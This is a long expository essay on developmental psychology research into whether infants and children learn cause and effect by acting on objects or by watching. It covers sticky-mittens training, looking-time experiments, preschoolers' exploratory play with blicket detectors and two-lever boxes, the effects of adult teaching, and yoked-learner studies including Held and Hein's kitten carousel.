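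Young infants have more trouble transferring what they have learned to a new mobile than to a new place. Jacquey and colleagues report that three-month-olds who had trained with a five-part mobile didn't treat it as the same one a day later if the experimenters had replaced more than two parts. For two-month-olds, replacing more than one part was enough. Infants of this age did transfer what they had learned to a different crib after one day. A change of room made no difference after one day but did after two weeks. By nine months, infants who had learned to work a toy train with a lever could work a different train up to two weeks later.

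Young infants who train with one mobile may understand what they are doing even if they fail to transfer the skill to a new one. They have no way to know which of the mobile's features matter. The ribbon, the shapes and the colours have always occurred together, so their effects are confounded. Infants who trained with several different mobiles did transfer the skill, as this explanation predicts. So did infants who had forgotten what the first mobile looked like, which suggests that remembering those details had prevented transfer.

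Watching can also restore what infants have learned by acting. Three-month-olds forget the mobile after a week or so, but if they see it moving for a few minutes, with no ribbon attached, they will kick the next day about as much as they did right after training. The reminder doesn't show them what kicking does, so they must have kept that knowledge in some form, and seeing the mobile made it available again.

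### Velcro mittens

Amy Needham and her colleagues let three-month-olds pick up toys before they had learned to grasp. The infants wore mittens covered in soft Velcro, and the light toys were covered in the matching hooks, so a baby could lift a toy by swiping at it. Parents ran the sessions for ten minutes a day over two weeks. Afterwards, trained infants made seven reaches in four minutes and untrained infants made five. Trained infants also looked at the toys they had used for twice as long as untrained infants did, but they looked at new toys for no longer.

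This method became popular, but in *The sticky mittens paradigm* (2020), van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed the 17 studies that followed and found only weak support for the idea that the mittens improve reaching. In one influential study, some infants wore the mittens, while others watched their parents move the toys and touch them to the infants' hands. The share of the test spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30% in the mittens group and from 5% to 12% among the observers. The mittens group gained more percentage points, but it started far ahead, and both groups' scores rose to about two and a half times their starting level.

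Because the mittens group had reached more even before training, the most striking claim for the method is also uncertain. Vanderbilt University's *Sticky mittens offer clues to infant development* (2016) described a follow-up to a study of 36 infants as evidence that such early experiences lay a foundation for later learning. At 15 months, a year after training, the mittens group held a toy for 56% of a play session, compared with 32% for the observers and 28% for untrained infants.

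Other researchers found no advantage for sticky mittens, or found an advantage for ordinary ones. In *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, 24 infants trained with one kind of mitten or the other for 16 days, and 13 others did not train. By the end, only the infants with ordinary mittens touched toys while looking at them significantly more than the untrained group did. *Bare fingers but no obvious influence of prickly velcro* (2015) argued that Needham's studies lacked critical control conditions. In *Learning from sticky mittens*, Needham (2021) replied to the later review with clarifications and data from a new study. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2021) answered in *Does sticky mittens training facilitate reaching and grasping development?* that they had begun as enthusiasts and were surprised to find the motor effects so weak.

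In the largest of these tests, *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds in Sweden to sticky mittens, observation or no training. They fixed their main analyses before collecting any data. Libertus had run several of the earlier studies that found an effect. Over the two weeks, infants in all three groups began to reach more often and spend more time reaching and grasping, but the mittens made no difference to either measure. Infants this age improve quickly without training, so researchers can easily mistake growth for a training effect in a small study.

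The mittens seem to have a more reliable effect on how infants see other people's actions. In the standard test, an infant watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infant loses interest. The toys then swap places. If the infant looks longer when the hand reaches for the other toy than when it reaches for the same one, the infant presumably saw the earlier reaches as aimed at a particular toy and not just at a spot. Three-month-olds usually don't look longer, but Jessica Sommerville and her colleagues found that they did after 200 seconds of play with sticky mittens. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent samples in which training improved infants' perception of actions.

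*Learning from their own actions* compared 30 infants who used the mittens with 30 who only observed, and found a benefit unique to acting. A test of 30 more infants showed that the benefit did not extend broadly to a new context. In *Infant action understanding*, Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024) found a similar effect with tool use in 80 nine-month-olds. Training improved the infants' understanding of actions, most of all among those who had been least skilled at using one object to get another.

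Acting may help here without being necessary. Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed the original data from 650 infants who could not yet reach, covering 30 experimental conditions. The infants' understanding of what they watched depended most on whether the hand visibly changed the object when it touched it and whether the scene made the person's goal clear. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) also found that three-month-olds can work out what someone is reaching for with no experience of reaching themselves. In the standard test, the hand merely touches the toy, and an infant who has never picked anything up may have no idea why anyone would do that. A few minutes with the mittens shows the infant what contact can lead to. *Exploring infant action processing* also suggests that training may work through the extra information it provides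 rather than through motor experience itself. If so, a clear enough demonstration might have the same effect.

In one mittens experiment, David Rakison and Lauren Krogh tested causal perception directly. They showed four-and-a-half-month-olds a red ball that moved up to a green ball and touched it, as in a collision, and then showed the event in reverse. Infants who had played with sticky mittens noticed the change in causal order, while infants who had worn ordinary mittens did not. Infants usually become sensitive to collisions like this at six or seven months, so a little experience of making things move may have advanced the ability by about two months. But the trained infants did not apply it to new situations, and van den Berg and Gredebäck consider the evidence preliminary.

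### Blocks and books

Most infants can grasp without help by eight months, so experimenters can vary how much they handle objects and measure the effects. *Toward a Causal Science of Early Play?* (Serino and Ossmy, 2025) describes a trial in which Schröder and colleagues randomly assigned eight-month-olds to eight weeks of daily block play or daily book-reading at home. Afterwards, eye tracking showed that the infants who had played with blocks were better at detecting a shape that differed from the others on a screen. They were no better at telling larger numbers of things from smaller ones.

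Families were assigned to the blocks at random, so differences between them can't easily explain the result. Nor can regular time on an activity with an adult, since the book-reading group had that too. Number sense did not improve, which makes a general boost to attention a less likely explanation. But the trial does not separate touch from sight. A baby who turns a block over also sees it from many angles, and might learn as much by watching someone else turn it. In a different experiment in van den Berg and Gredebäck's review, six-month-olds were better at mentally rotating an object after they had handled it, but not after they had only observed it. Recognising shapes also doesn't show that a baby understands cause and effect.

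Most research on play is correlational, and one of the mittens studies shows how correlations can mislead. Four-month-olds who had trained with sticky mittens were no better at mental rotation than those who had not yet trained. Yet among the trained infants, those who looked at and touched the toys more during training did better on the test. A researcher who saw only this second result might have concluded that handling the toys taught the infants to rotate objects in their minds. It is at least as likely that some infants were more alert or more advanced, and so engaged more with the toys and did better on the test.

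Muentener, Herrig and Schulz (2018), in *The Efficiency of Infants' Exploratory Play Is Related to Longer-Term Cognitive Development*, face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They followed 130 infants, aged 5 to 19 months at the start, for nine months. At each of up to four visits, they measured five aspects of exploratory play, such as how fast an infant reached for a new toy and whether it copied an adult's action. Only one measure, which they called efficiency, was at all stable from visit to visit. To calculate it, they gave the infant a toy with several hidden functions, such as a squeaking button or a spinning ball, and divided the number of functions the infant found by the seconds it spent touching the toy.

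Infants who explored more efficiently had somewhat larger vocabularies at the end of the nine months. At age three, 38 of the children came back, and 36 completed an IQ test, with an average score of 120. Efficiency correlated with IQ at 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in IQ. Muentener and colleagues leave open whether efficient exploration makes children more intelligent or intelligent children explore more efficiently.

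The score can also be higher for an infant who finds fewer functions. An infant who finds two in 20 seconds and then loses interest scores 0.1, while one who plays for five minutes and finds all six scores 0.02. The score may therefore measure how quickly infants take in what they see more than how much they learn by handling objects. Muentener and colleagues consider a similar possibility, because the speed at which infants lose interest in a picture also predicts later IQ, and that test involves no handling.

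### Expecting without touching

The evidence that infants understand objects before they can handle them comes mostly from how long they look. Researchers such as Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon show infants two closely matched events, one possible and one impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible one, the researchers infer that it violated an expectation. In one experiment, an object falls behind a screen that hides a shelf. When the screen goes up, the object is either on the shelf or below it, as if it had passed through the shelf. Goddu and Gopnik report that four-month-olds look longer when it is below. Between four and nine months, infants also look longer at objects that float without support or jump from one place to another, and one study found such reactions to impossible events at two and a half months.

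Critics have long doubted that looking times can support such conclusions, because an infant may look longer at an event only because it looks different from earlier ones. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues tested this in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (2024), which combined 76 published and unpublished studies. They found that infants look longer at things that look new and, independently, at things that conflict with what they should expect. OneNeuro Initiative's *Babies' long looks* (2024) presents this as a validation of the method.

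Researchers disagree about what infants' expectations consist of. Spelke holds that infants have general knowledge of how objects behave. On a rival view, infants are simply very good at tracking what usually follows what, and an unusual sequence surprises them. The main evidence for the rival view is that infants' expectations develop piecemeal. Goddu and Gopnik note that infants realise at four months that a short object can't hide a tall one behind it, but don't realise until seven months that a short container can't hide a tall object inside it. An infant who understood height and solidity in general should realise both at the same age.

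On either view, though, infants have these expectations before they have much practice handling objects. If the expectations are learned regularities, the youngest infants must have learned most of them by watching. The two sides disagree about whether this knowledge is causal or only predictive.

An experiment with pictures shows why this question is hard to answer. Infants saw pictures A and B together, always followed by picture C. They also saw that C followed A alone but did not follow B alone. Eight-month-olds then looked for C after seeing A but not after seeing B. Five-month-olds did not show this pattern. Someone watching the two-lever box makes the same inference as the eight-month-olds after seeing each lever pressed alone. But the infants could have made it with a purely predictive model, in which A is a sign of C. Goddu and Gopnik argue that an infant would show causal understanding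 only by using what it had seen to bring about C.

Toddlers often fail when researchers ask them to act on such knowledge. Two-year-olds who see a ball drop above a hidden shelf search for it underneath the shelf, as though it had fallen through, even though four-month-olds look longer at that outcome. Monkeys make the same mistake. Researchers who credit infants with this knowledge say that the toddlers temporarily forget it and fall back on a habitual response. Goddu and Gopnik prefer the explanation that the early expectations are not general enough to guide action.

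The tasks also make different demands. An infant in the looking experiment sees where the ball ended up and only has to find it odd. The toddler has to remember the hidden shelf, work out where the ball is before seeing it, and choose where to reach. A child could know enough to recognise a wrong answer but not enough to produce the right one. This would leave a role for action, even if watching comes first. Infants younger than about nine months often can't work out which end of a rake will pull a toy closer, and learning to use a spoon takes about ten months of practice. Goddu and Gopnik suggest that early expectations may guide infants' first purposeful actions, and that the results of those actions then lead to causal understanding. This could happen, for example, when infants test objects that have surprised them, as they tend to do.

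### When movement comes late

Children with physical limitations offer a more direct test of whether action is necessary. Infants with spina bifida, a condition present from birth that often weakens the legs, usually crawl late. Serino and Ossmy describe a study by Joseph Campos and colleagues in which these infants were also late to find hidden objects and to follow an adult's pointing or gaze. They caught up after they began to crawl.

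Most infants with spina bifida can use their hands, so handling objects does not seem to have been enough for them to develop these skills on the usual schedule. But the condition can affect the brain as well as the legs, and a slowly maturing nervous system might by itself delay both crawling and searching. A study of eight-month-olds by Rosanne Kermoian and Campos makes that explanation less likely. Infants who could not yet crawl but had used a wheeled walker were much better at finding an object in one of two hiding places than infants who had neither crawled nor used one. The walker users could move around because someone had put them in a walker, not because their bodies had matured early. Infants who could only drag themselves along on their bellies did no better than those who could not move around at all, perhaps because dragging takes so much effort that they have little attention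 left for their surroundings. The study was not a randomised experiment, so the parents who provided walkers may have differed in other ways.

These studies concern moving around rather than grasping. Therapists have given Velcro mittens and toys to children with cerebral palsy since at least the 1980s, but their aim was to help the children use their arms and hands, and we can learn little about what those children understood from the work that van den Berg and Gredebäck review. Looking times would be a better test than searching, because a child who can't reach for a ball may fail to find it while knowing exactly where it is. If a child who had never held anything looked longer at a ball that seemed to have fallen through a shelf, handling would not be necessary for expecting the shelf to stop the ball.

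## Do children experiment when they play?

An infant who looks longer at an impossible event may only find it odd. To learn why it happened, the infant needs more evidence, which babies can get by handling objects by the end of their first year. If children experiment when they play, their actions should depend on what they don't yet know. They should pick the object that puzzles them and do something to it that could answer their question.

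### Balls that pass through walls

Stahl and Feigenson (*Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, 2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy car or ball that rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top was visible above the screen. When the experimenter removed the screen, some infants saw the toy in front of the wall and others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through. Another group watched her push a toy along a surface, and the toy either stayed on the surface or went over the edge and hung in the air.

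Each infant then had a minute with that toy and a new one. The 20 infants who had seen an ordinary event showed no preference, while the 20 who had seen an impossible event spent more time with the toy they had just watched. Those who had seen it go through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. They did not do these things with the new toy.

It makes sense to bang an object to check whether it is solid, and to drop it to check whether it falls. But each group had only ten infants, and the result for dropping fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, also point out that the infants may have been trying to make the strange event happen again, with no interest in its cause.

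Perez and Feigenson reasoned that infants who explore because they want an explanation should stop once they have one. They first repeated the wall event with 46 infants. Over 30 seconds, those who had seen the toy pass through the wall handled it for 3.8 seconds longer than a new toy, while those who had seen the wall stop it handled both toys equally. Another 20 infants saw the toy pass through, and then the experimenter turned the wall around to reveal a large hole. These infants spent slightly less time on the toy than on the new one. A second group of 20 also showed no preference, but this group's difference from the infants who had seen no hole was only marginally significant.

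The hole may have distracted the infants and made them forget what the toy had done, but Perez and Feigenson answer that infants looked at the wall with the hole for about as long as others looked at the solid wall. The longer infants looked at the hole, the more they then preferred the new toy, whereas looking longer at the solid wall had no such effect.

Nobody seems to have published a failed replication of the basic finding. A different team, Sim and Xu, found that 13-month-olds spent more time reaching into a box of many-coloured balls if an experimenter had just drawn balls of only one colour from it. The direct replication, however, comes from the original laboratory and measured how long infants handled the toy, not whether they banged or dropped it. The more striking result, about banging and dropping, therefore still rests mainly on the first 40 infants.

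Surprise also helps infants learn by watching. In other experiments, Stahl and Feigenson moved the toy up and down while a squeak played. When the squeak played again later, infants who had seen the toy do something impossible looked towards it, and infants who had seen an ordinary event did not. Both groups had only ten seconds to look at the outcome, so longer looking does not explain the difference. General excitement does not explain it either, because infants who saw one toy do something impossible did not learn the sound of a different toy brought out straight afterwards. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, describe surprise as a prompt for infants to revise their "working model of the world". In these experiments, surprise seems to have influenced both what the infants handled and what they learned from a demonstration.

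### Beliefs about balance

Surprise alone would be a poor guide to what is worth exploring. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025) notes that children who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on random ones, like the pattern of raindrops, from which there is nothing to learn. A child may also have good reason to explore something unsurprising, such as a box that always works but could work in several ways.

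*Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning* (Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2012) treats both cases as forms of the same uncertainty. Suppose a child thinks the idea that blocks balance at their middle is nine times more likely than the idea that they balance where the weight is even. She then sees a lopsided block balance away from its middle, which is nine times more likely under the second idea. By Bayes' rule, she should now consider the two ideas equally likely. A child who began with no preference and saw evidence that fitted both ideas equally well would be just as uncertain, so both children would have something to find out.

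In one experiment, some six- and seven-year-olds believed that every block balances at its middle, while others took weight into account. An experimenter balanced a lopsided block on a post, either at its middle or nearer its heavy end, with a hidden magnet to hold it in place. These children played more with the block when its position contradicted their belief and more with a new toy when it did not. Four- and five-year-olds with no settled belief preferred the new toy in both cases. Because the same balanced block attracted one group of older children and not the other, its appearance alone can't explain their interest.

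In follow-up experiments, children tended to mention the magnet as the reason the block stayed up only when the block had contradicted their belief. Without a magnet, they changed their predictions about where such blocks would balance. The magnet therefore let children explain a strange event without giving up their belief, much as the hole in the wall did.

### The two-lever box

In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) studied evidence that is ambiguous but not surprising. They gave 64 preschoolers, with an average age of four years and nine months, a red box containing a duck and a puppet made of drinking straws. Like the box described at the start, it had one lever for each figure. The figures came up through the middle of the lid, so their positions didn't show which lever moved which figure.

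For 16 of the children, the evidence was confounded. The child pressed one lever and the experimenter pressed the other, always on a count of three, and both figures popped up. They did this three times. The other 48 children also saw each lever work alone, in one of three ways:

- The child and experimenter pressed together twice and then each took a turn alone, so that each figure appeared three times, as it did for the first group.
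- They pressed together once and then took turns, so that there were three rounds in all, as there were for the first group.
- They pressed together, the experimenter pressed each lever by herself, and they pressed together again, so that the child never worked the box alone.

These variations matter because children might lose interest in a box after seeing it work more often, or after having it to themselves. The experimenter then put the red box next to a new yellow one with a single lever and left the child alone for a minute. Children usually prefer a new toy, and those in the first two comparison groups did. Those in the third divided their time about equally between the boxes. Children who had seen only the confounded evidence spent more time with the old box.

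Of those 16 children, 12 pressed and released each lever separately at some point. This gave them the evidence they needed to work out which lever controlled which figure, but it doesn't show that they pressed the levers for that reason. Between 31% and 50% of the children in the comparison groups did the same, although they had already seen what each lever did. The children with confounded evidence also spent longer with the box, and a child who tries many things will eventually press the two levers separately. Many may have pressed them just because they enjoyed making a duck appear.

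So the experiment gives good evidence that preschoolers notice when they don't know how something works and spend their time on it. This could help them learn even if they press the levers at random. The experiment gives weaker evidence that they know which action would be informative.

### How much is a test worth?

Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, set out to test whether children choose informative actions. To say which actions those are, they used expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that an action is expected to bring. If a learner gives her hypotheses the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, her uncertainty is the entropy

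H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

in bits. Choosing between two equally likely possibilities involves one bit of uncertainty. The expected information gain of an action is the entropy before it, minus the average entropy after it:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result).

Cook and colleagues used plastic beads that snap together and a blicket detector, a box that lights up or plays music when certain objects are put on it. Suppose half of all beads activate the machine, and a pair of new beads has just done so. Either only the first bead works, only the second works, or both do. These three possibilities are equally likely, so the child's uncertainty (entropy) is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If she tests the first bead alone, the machine will activate with probability ⅔, leaving two equally likely possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty. With probability ⅓ it will stay off, and she will know that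 only the second bead works, leaving 0 bits. Her expected remaining uncertainty is therefore ⅔ ≈ 0.667 bits, and her expected information gain is 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.92 bits. If she tests the whole pair again, the machine is certain to activate and she gains no information.

If 95% of beads work, both beads in the pair probably work, with a probability of about 0.905. The probability that only the first works is about 0.048, as is the probability that only the second does. The entropy is already only 0.55 bits. Testing one bead would leave 0.27 bits on average, so the expected gain is only about 0.28 bits.

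In the first experiment, 60 preschoolers watched the experimenter put four beads on the machine, one at a time. All four beads set off the machine for 20 of the children, and only two did for the other 40. Each child then saw two new pairs of beads set off the machine. The child could pull one pair apart, but the beads in the other were glued together. The child then played freely for a minute. The researchers counted her as running the informative test only if she separated the loose pair and tried each bead by itself.

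Of the 20 children who had seen every bead work, only one (5%) did this, and 13 never pulled the pair apart. Among the children who had seen only some beads work, the rate was 45% in one group of 20 and 50% in the other. The only difference between these two groups was that the machine responded to just the second bead the child tried in the 45% group, and to both beads in the 50% group.

The researchers sorted what children did into seven categories, such as playing with the beads alone or putting the glued pair on the machine, and children in every group used about four. Uncertainty made children more likely to run the test but did not make their play more varied, which answers the main doubt about the two-lever box.

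The second experiment used only the glued pair. During pilot work, a few children had stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine, a method the researchers had not thought of. Of 20 new children who had seen only some beads work, nine (45%) tried both ends this way without being shown how. Of 20 who had seen every bead work, one (5%) did. The children had designed a good test, given their belief that a bead must touch the machine to work it. That belief was wrong, because the experimenter controlled the machine with a hidden switch and anything that pressed the platform would have set it off.

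Expected information gain predicts the direction of these results better than their size. The figure of 95% is only an illustration, and a child who has seen four out of four beads work might conclude that five in six do. Testing one bead would then be expected to yield about 0.59 bits, almost two-thirds of the yield when half of beads work, yet these children ran the test about a tenth as often. They may have assumed that all beads work. Nine children in the first experiment also tested the second bead after the first had failed, which should have given them no new information because the second then had to be the one that worked. Cook and colleagues had expected children to want to confirm the answer.

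### Poor scientists at school

More than half of the children who had reason to run the bead test never ran it. Cook and colleagues did not predict that children would experiment methodically, and they expected that more variables or a familiar subject could easily disrupt children's ability to experiment. Their study doesn't show whether children already understood that they should isolate a cause or worked it out during the session. It recorded what the children did but not what they learned, so we don't know whether those who ran the test could have said which beads worked.

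Psychologists who study science education, such as David Klahr and Deanna Kuhn, have found many faults in children's experiments. Their research focuses on the control of variables, which means changing one factor while keeping the others the same. Schoolchildren often change several factors at once, or repeat an action because they like its result. Adults make similar mistakes. Lapidow and Walker (2022) review this research in *Clarifying the Causal Logic of a Classic Control of Variables Task* and report its usual conclusion that people of all ages rarely control variables correctly without extensive training. On this view, a preschooler who pulls two beads apart does not understand the logic of an experiment, because if she did, she would still be able to apply it at ten.

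School tasks, however, demand more than the bead machine does. Bonawitz and colleagues, who ran the balance study, point out that these tasks often involve many variables and require children to explain their reasoning. An answer also tends to count as correct only if the child ignores her earlier beliefs and goes by the new data alone. A child who thinks heavy objects sink faster may have good reasons to keep that belief after one odd result.

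Part of the difficulty may also be deciding what to investigate. In *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?*, Kuhn and Dean (2005) suggested to low-performing sixth graders that they focus on the role of a single factor. This made the students significantly better at controlling the other factors, although the suggestion did not mention controlling them. With the bead machine, there is an obvious question about two beads, whereas in a school project children may have to find the question themselves.

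Lapidow and Walker argue that one of the classic tests was flawed. In that test, which Judith Tschirgi published in 1980, someone bakes a good cake with honey, wheat flour and butter, and suspects that only the honey made it good. Participants choose an experiment to test this. The supposedly correct answer is to replace the honey and keep the rest. Most people preferred to keep the honey and replace the rest, apparently because they wanted another good cake.

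But the suspicion has two parts, and replacing the flour and fat is a reasonable way to test the second. Using replacements also makes the results ambiguous. If sugar replaces the honey and the cake is still good, the honey may have been irrelevant, or sugar may work just as well. To tell which, participants have to make the odd assumption that sugar has no effect on the cake.

Lapidow and Walker rebuilt the task around a blicket detector with three slots. Blue blocks made it play music and yellow blocks did not. Three white blocks of unknown type then made it play, and a character guessed that only the square one was responsible. Participants chose how to test the square block and, separately, how to test the other two. Each time, they could add yellow blocks, which would give a clear result but might stop the music, or blue blocks, which would keep the music playing but reveal nothing.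 A clear majority of 7-year-olds, 9-year-olds and adults chose the informative option both times, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

This is strong evidence that children can value information over a pleasant result. But they only had to recognise the better of two pictures, so it does not show that they could have designed the experiments. The preschoolers who stood the glued beads on end did invent a test, but for a much simpler problem. Young children seem able to isolate a cause when the possible causes are few and they can see how to separate them. The classroom research shows that little of this ability carries over to harder problems without help.

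### Play that wastes effort

Another objection is that most play looks nothing like an efficient search for information. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, accept the evidence that children explore more when they are uncertain, but think focusing on it has hidden what is most distinctive about play. Children go down slides backwards and try to cross the dining room without touching the floor. These rules make the task harder, often long after the child has mastered the movements involved.

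In one experiment, 24 children aged three to six saw pairs of cartoon characters do the same job and had to say which was playing. For example, one character ran straight to a box to get a key, and the other hopped there in a spiral. All but one of the children picked the inefficient character at least two times out of three. In another experiment, the researchers gave four- and five-year-olds ways to make a fetching job harder, such as pencils just out of reach on a wall. The children fetched things efficiently when an adult asked for help, but took on needless effort when she asked them to play a game of fetching the same things. Children showed the same difference when they had to search for something.

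Chu and Schulz do not conclude that play is random, because children who hop to the box have given themselves a new goal and can pursue it quite efficiently. Inventing problems and planning how to solve them might teach children something useful in the long run, but the experiments did not test this. If so, expected information gain about the object at hand is too narrow a measure of the purpose of play.

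Their argument also limits what we can conclude from the laboratory studies. In one, four- to eight-year-olds shook a box of marbles longer when it was harder to tell from the sound what was inside. Chu and Schulz suspect that a child alone with the same materials might never shake the box, and would instead roll the marbles across a table or put the box on top of them to make a car. In the bead machine study, children likewise had a specific puzzle, few distractions and an adult who wondered aloud what made the machine go. The studies show that children can experiment in such conditions, but they don't measure how often children do so at home.

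There is some evidence that children learn from what they do in play. The children in the balance study changed their predictions after exploring a block with no magnet. Schulz and Bonawitz also cite a study in which preschoolers played with a gear toy and used the results to work out whether one gear drove another or a common cause drove both. It is a separate question whether they would have learned as much by watching someone else get those results.

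### When an adult shows how it works

Children often meet a new object together with someone who already knows how to use it. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) investigated how this changes children's play. They built a toy out of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, a button inside another turned on a light, a pad played notes, and a mirror inside another set of tubes reversed the child's face.

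The study included 85 preschoolers. For one group, the experimenter said she would show how her toy worked, then pulled the squeaking tube twice. For a second group, she did the same but then interrupted herself, saying she had forgotten to do something. For a third, she pretended to find the toy and make it squeak by accident. For a fourth, she showed none of the toy's functions. She told every child to try to figure out how the toy worked, then left.

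| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Accidental squeak | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No function shown | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who received the full lesson also spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident.

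Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the taught children drew a sensible conclusion. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to do one thing or several. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would always show only the squeak if that were all it did, but might do so only one time in ten if it did more. After the lesson, the child should put the probability of further functions at 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09. An accidental squeak gives her no evidence about the rest of the toy, so her estimate should stay at one half. The interrupted teacher might have been about to show something else. In each case, the child's play depends on how she thinks the adult chose what to show.

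A second experiment, with 64 children, supports this account. Children who overheard the lesson given to another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by those who received it directly. Children who overheard the same lesson given to their own parent found 1.31. The children may have assumed that another child needs to learn the same things they do, but that an adult might not. The researchers could not entirely rule out that the children paid less attention to their parents than to an unfamiliar child.

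Teaching may not always narrow exploration. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, separated the demonstration in a lesson from the adult's comment that it matters. They tested 148 preschoolers in Hungary with a toy that also had four functions. An adult showed some children one function and said that this was how the toy could be played with. Others explored until they found a function themselves, and the adult then made the same comment. Further groups saw a demonstration or made a discovery without the comment, and one group simply played.

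The comment led children to spend about half their time on the chosen function, whether an adult had demonstrated it or they had discovered it themselves. Children who saw a demonstration with the comment tried 4.4 kinds of action on average and found 0.72 of the other three functions. Those who heard the comment after making the discovery themselves tried 5.8 kinds of action and found 1.09, which was not significantly different from the result for children who had simply played. An adult can therefore point out what matters without discouraging a child from exploring further, at least if the child has found it first.

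But the evidence for this is mixed. In the main comparison, the difference in functions found was not significant once the researchers corrected for making two comparisons. In another analysis, the comment reduced the variety of children's actions overall, with no clear sign that it mattered who had found the function. The researchers also replaced ten children in the discovery groups who were unwilling or unable to find a function on their own, so we can learn little from the results about the children who might have needed a demonstration most.

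## Does it matter who performs the action?

Children who receive a lesson explore a toy less than children who play freely, so they see less of what it can do. The yoked design, which Watson used with infants and hanging toys, removes this difference by giving a second learner exactly the events that the first one produced. If the first learner still understands more, better data can't be the reason.

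In theory, the person who acts should not understand more than someone who watches. As with the two lights, an intervention is equally informative whoever makes it, so a watcher who had a perfect memory, the same starting beliefs and knowledge of what had been set from outside would reach the same conclusions. Real watchers may do worse because they forget, attend to the wrong thing or don't know why the other person acted.

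Yoked learners may also do worse because of the experiment itself. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self directed learning*, warn that lack of control may distract them, and that people who choose know what is coming next while their partners have to catch up. Choosers may simply be more engaged. If they can stop as soon as they understand the device, a slower partner may run out of evidence before understanding it.

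### Two kittens on a carousel

The best-known yoked experiment used kittens. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported on ten pairs, most of which had lived in darkness until the experiment began. As Bermejo et al. (2020) describe it, each pair spent three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried its partner through the same movements, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had been carried did not tell the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that vision develops normally only if animals move themselves.

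One objection is that the test required the kittens to use their eyes to guide their steps, which only the walkers had practised. The riders might have seen the drop without knowing what to do about it. But the riders also failed to blink at an approaching object, and blinking takes no practice at walking.

Another objection is that the riders may have stopped paying attention. Their view changed only when the other kitten walked, no matter how they moved their legs, so they may have learned that what they saw had nothing to do with them. Richard Walk and his colleagues later reported that kittens could learn to perceive depth without walking if they had interesting moving objects to watch. If so, the riders in the carousel failed to learn mainly because they had no reason to look, rather than because they weren't moving themselves. In any case, the experiment tested how kittens guide their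 bodies by sight, not whether acting helps a learner work out what causes what. Psychologists studied that question in people.

### Launching a rocket

Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students to imagine that they were engineers testing a rocket. The temperature and pressure could each be high or low, and the rocket either launched or didn't. High temperature caused high pressure 80% of the time, high pressure caused a launch 80% of the time, and neither effect ever occurred without its cause. Each student learned about one system like this by watching 50 tests and about another by running 50 tests, setting one of the two variables each time. One of the systems was presented as perfume making instead, to hide that both had the same structure.

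When students only watched the tests, most decided that temperature and pressure were separate causes of the launch, which was inconsistent with the records. Temperature was high in 25 tests and pressure in 20. If the two were unrelated, both should have been high in about ten tests, but both were high in 20. When students ran the tests themselves, the correct chain was their most common answer, but their choices as a group were still not significantly different from guessing.

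The students who intervened also had better data than those who watched, so this was not a yoked comparison. By setting the pressure high while the temperature was low, they could see the rocket launch four times out of five. Watchers could not learn this, because the pressure never rose by itself. But across four studies, Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, traced the advantage of intervening to timing rather than to differences in information. People who intervene can assume that whatever changes next is probably a result of what they did. In the rocket task, watchers saw the temperature and pressure together and then the launch, which made the first two look like separate causes, while students who set the temperature saw the pressure afterwards.

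A watcher can also use timing as a cue if she sees someone's hand move before anything else changes. David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir gave watchers this cue in a 2006 experiment, which Gureckis and Markant use to illustrate learning by intervention. Sobel and Kushnir showed 34 students four coloured lights on a computer screen. Each light had a button, and turning on one light could turn on others, with each connection working 80% of the time. Students could also cover a light to take it out of the circuit. Half of them chose what to do, pressing buttons at least 25 times for each of four circuits. The other half watched an icon of a scientist move to the same buttons and press them in the same order. For each circuit, the students then answered 12 questions about which lights controlled which. Students who chose what to do got all 12 right for 54% of the circuits, compared with 29% for those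 who watched.

In a second experiment, with 48 students, the yoked group pressed the buttons themselves but followed instructions about which to press. They got 20% of the circuits entirely right, compared with 49% for the choosers, so the benefit did not come from pressing buttons. Lagnado and Sloman had found no difference between choosing and following instructions. Sobel and Kushnir suggest that the earlier task was too hard to reveal a difference, since fewer than 20% of the answers in either group were correct.

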